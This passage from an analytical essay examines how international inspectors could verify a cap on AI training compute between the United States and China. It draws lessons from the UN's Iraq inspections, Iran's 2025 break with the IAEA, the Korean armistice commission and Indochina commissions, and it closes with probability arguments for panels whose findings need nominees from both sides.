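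The UN's next inspectorate for Iraq tried to learn from this. Its inspectors were UN employees paid by the UN, and its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade inspectors' findings for it. A team checking a cap on computation could copy both rules, though it might receive fewer tips because intelligence agencies like to get something in return.

### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

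Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows that inspectors can lose access without anyone proving they did something wrong. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, while China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

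Iranian officials accused the agency's Argentine head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack. They also said, without proving it, that captured documents showed the agency passing information to Israel. But Grossi said that week that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Iran suspended cooperation anyway, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. A September deal in Cairo to let them resume work collapsed after European governments brought back UN sanctions, and Iran formally ended it in November.

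The attacks greatly reduced what inspectors knew about Iran's uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. At the end of 2025, inspectors still could not verify where it was.

A government will consider what others might do with inspectors' findings before letting them in, even though Iran had its own reasons to shut inspectors out and Israel did not need a board resolution to attack. Suppose a Singaporean team reports that a Chinese training run probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and within a week Washington tightens chip controls and cites the report. Even if the team had been fair, Beijing would see the report as the first stage of an American punishment and might refuse the next visit. Agreeing in advance on a waiting period between a finding and any penalty would help by letting the accused side answer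 first, though nothing would force an angry government to respect it.

### Letting each side choose inspectors

The United States and China have used neutral inspectors to monitor each other once before. The armistice that halted the Korean War in 1953 barred both sides from bringing in new kinds of weapons and set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Koreans nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Teams with members from both pairs of countries monitored five ports of entry in the North and five in the South.

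The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which monitored the Korean armistice, worked badly. The Swedes and Swiss complained that the North kept them from seeing much, while the Americans regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak members working in the South as spies. With two votes on each side, the commission could not agree on who had broken the rules. In 1956 the American-led command ended inspections in the South, and a year later it renounced the armistice's limit on new weapons.

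Adding a neutral chair solves only part of this problem. The 1954 agreements on Indochina created commissions chaired by India, with Canada and Poland as the other members. In 1962 the Indian and Canadian members of the Vietnam commission found that both North and South Vietnam had violated the agreement, and Poland dissented. India's vote broke the deadlock, but the war continued.

Mixed teams for AI would need to exclude the rival's nationals, because the main benefit of outside inspectors is that the rival's own people never see inside the host's data centres. Beijing could nominate Brazilians or Kazakhs, and Washington could nominate Canadians or Japanese. Each government could also strike a few names from the other's list in advance, much as members of the chemical weapons treaty can reject individual inspectors before an inspection is announced.

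### A wider coalition and shared hardware

Including non-aligned countries in a coalition would make a false report harder to arrange, but it would also make a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each government had an independent 5% chance of leaking a secret, the risk that at least one would leak it would be about 10% with two governments and 26% with six. Small mixed teams drawn from a large pool of countries would therefore be safer than teams with members from every country. Many of the less aligned countries would also need training in testing frontier AI models, and Britain's free software could provide some of it.

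In both the UNSCOM and Crypto AG cases, one side's intelligence service controlled the equipment. Joint inspection of the hardware addresses that problem. American, Chinese and third-country engineers could take apart randomly chosen copies of the equipment, as the Norwegians did with British seals in 2010. They would have to check the whole system, including power supplies, software updates and anything that can send a signal, because the Americans in Iraq hid their equipment in a relay. Joint inspection would not prevent inspectors from remembering what they saw, or resolve disputes over what an odd result means.

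### Rulings that need both sides' nominees

For those disputes, the two governments could require at least one nominee from each side to sign any finding of a violation. The inspected country's nominees could then block most findings against it, which could repeat the Korean deadlock. But a finding signed by nominees from both sides would be very hard to dismiss.

Requiring a Chinese nominee to sign a panel's reports could cause it to miss more violations but make the ones it reports more credible. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that China has exceeded the cap. A panel that leans toward Washington would report a violation 95% of the time if there was one, and 30% of the time if there wasn't. Its report would raise the observer's estimate only to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.24), or 44%. If a Chinese nominee had to sign, the panel might report a violation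 just 40% of the time if there was one, but only 1% of the time if there wasn't. Its report would raise the estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.008), or 91%.

In the harsher version of the earlier game, a government stops cheating once its chance of being caught is above one-third, so a 40% chance would be just enough. That holds only if China's nominees are willing to sign some true findings against China. If Beijing could punish them for signing, the 40% would fall toward zero and the panel would no longer deter cheating. Nominees from third countries, with long fixed terms and pay that neither government controls, would be safer than serving Chinese or American officials. The panel could also publish each member's measurements when it failed to agree, so that a nominee who refused to sign would still have to put a measurement on record.
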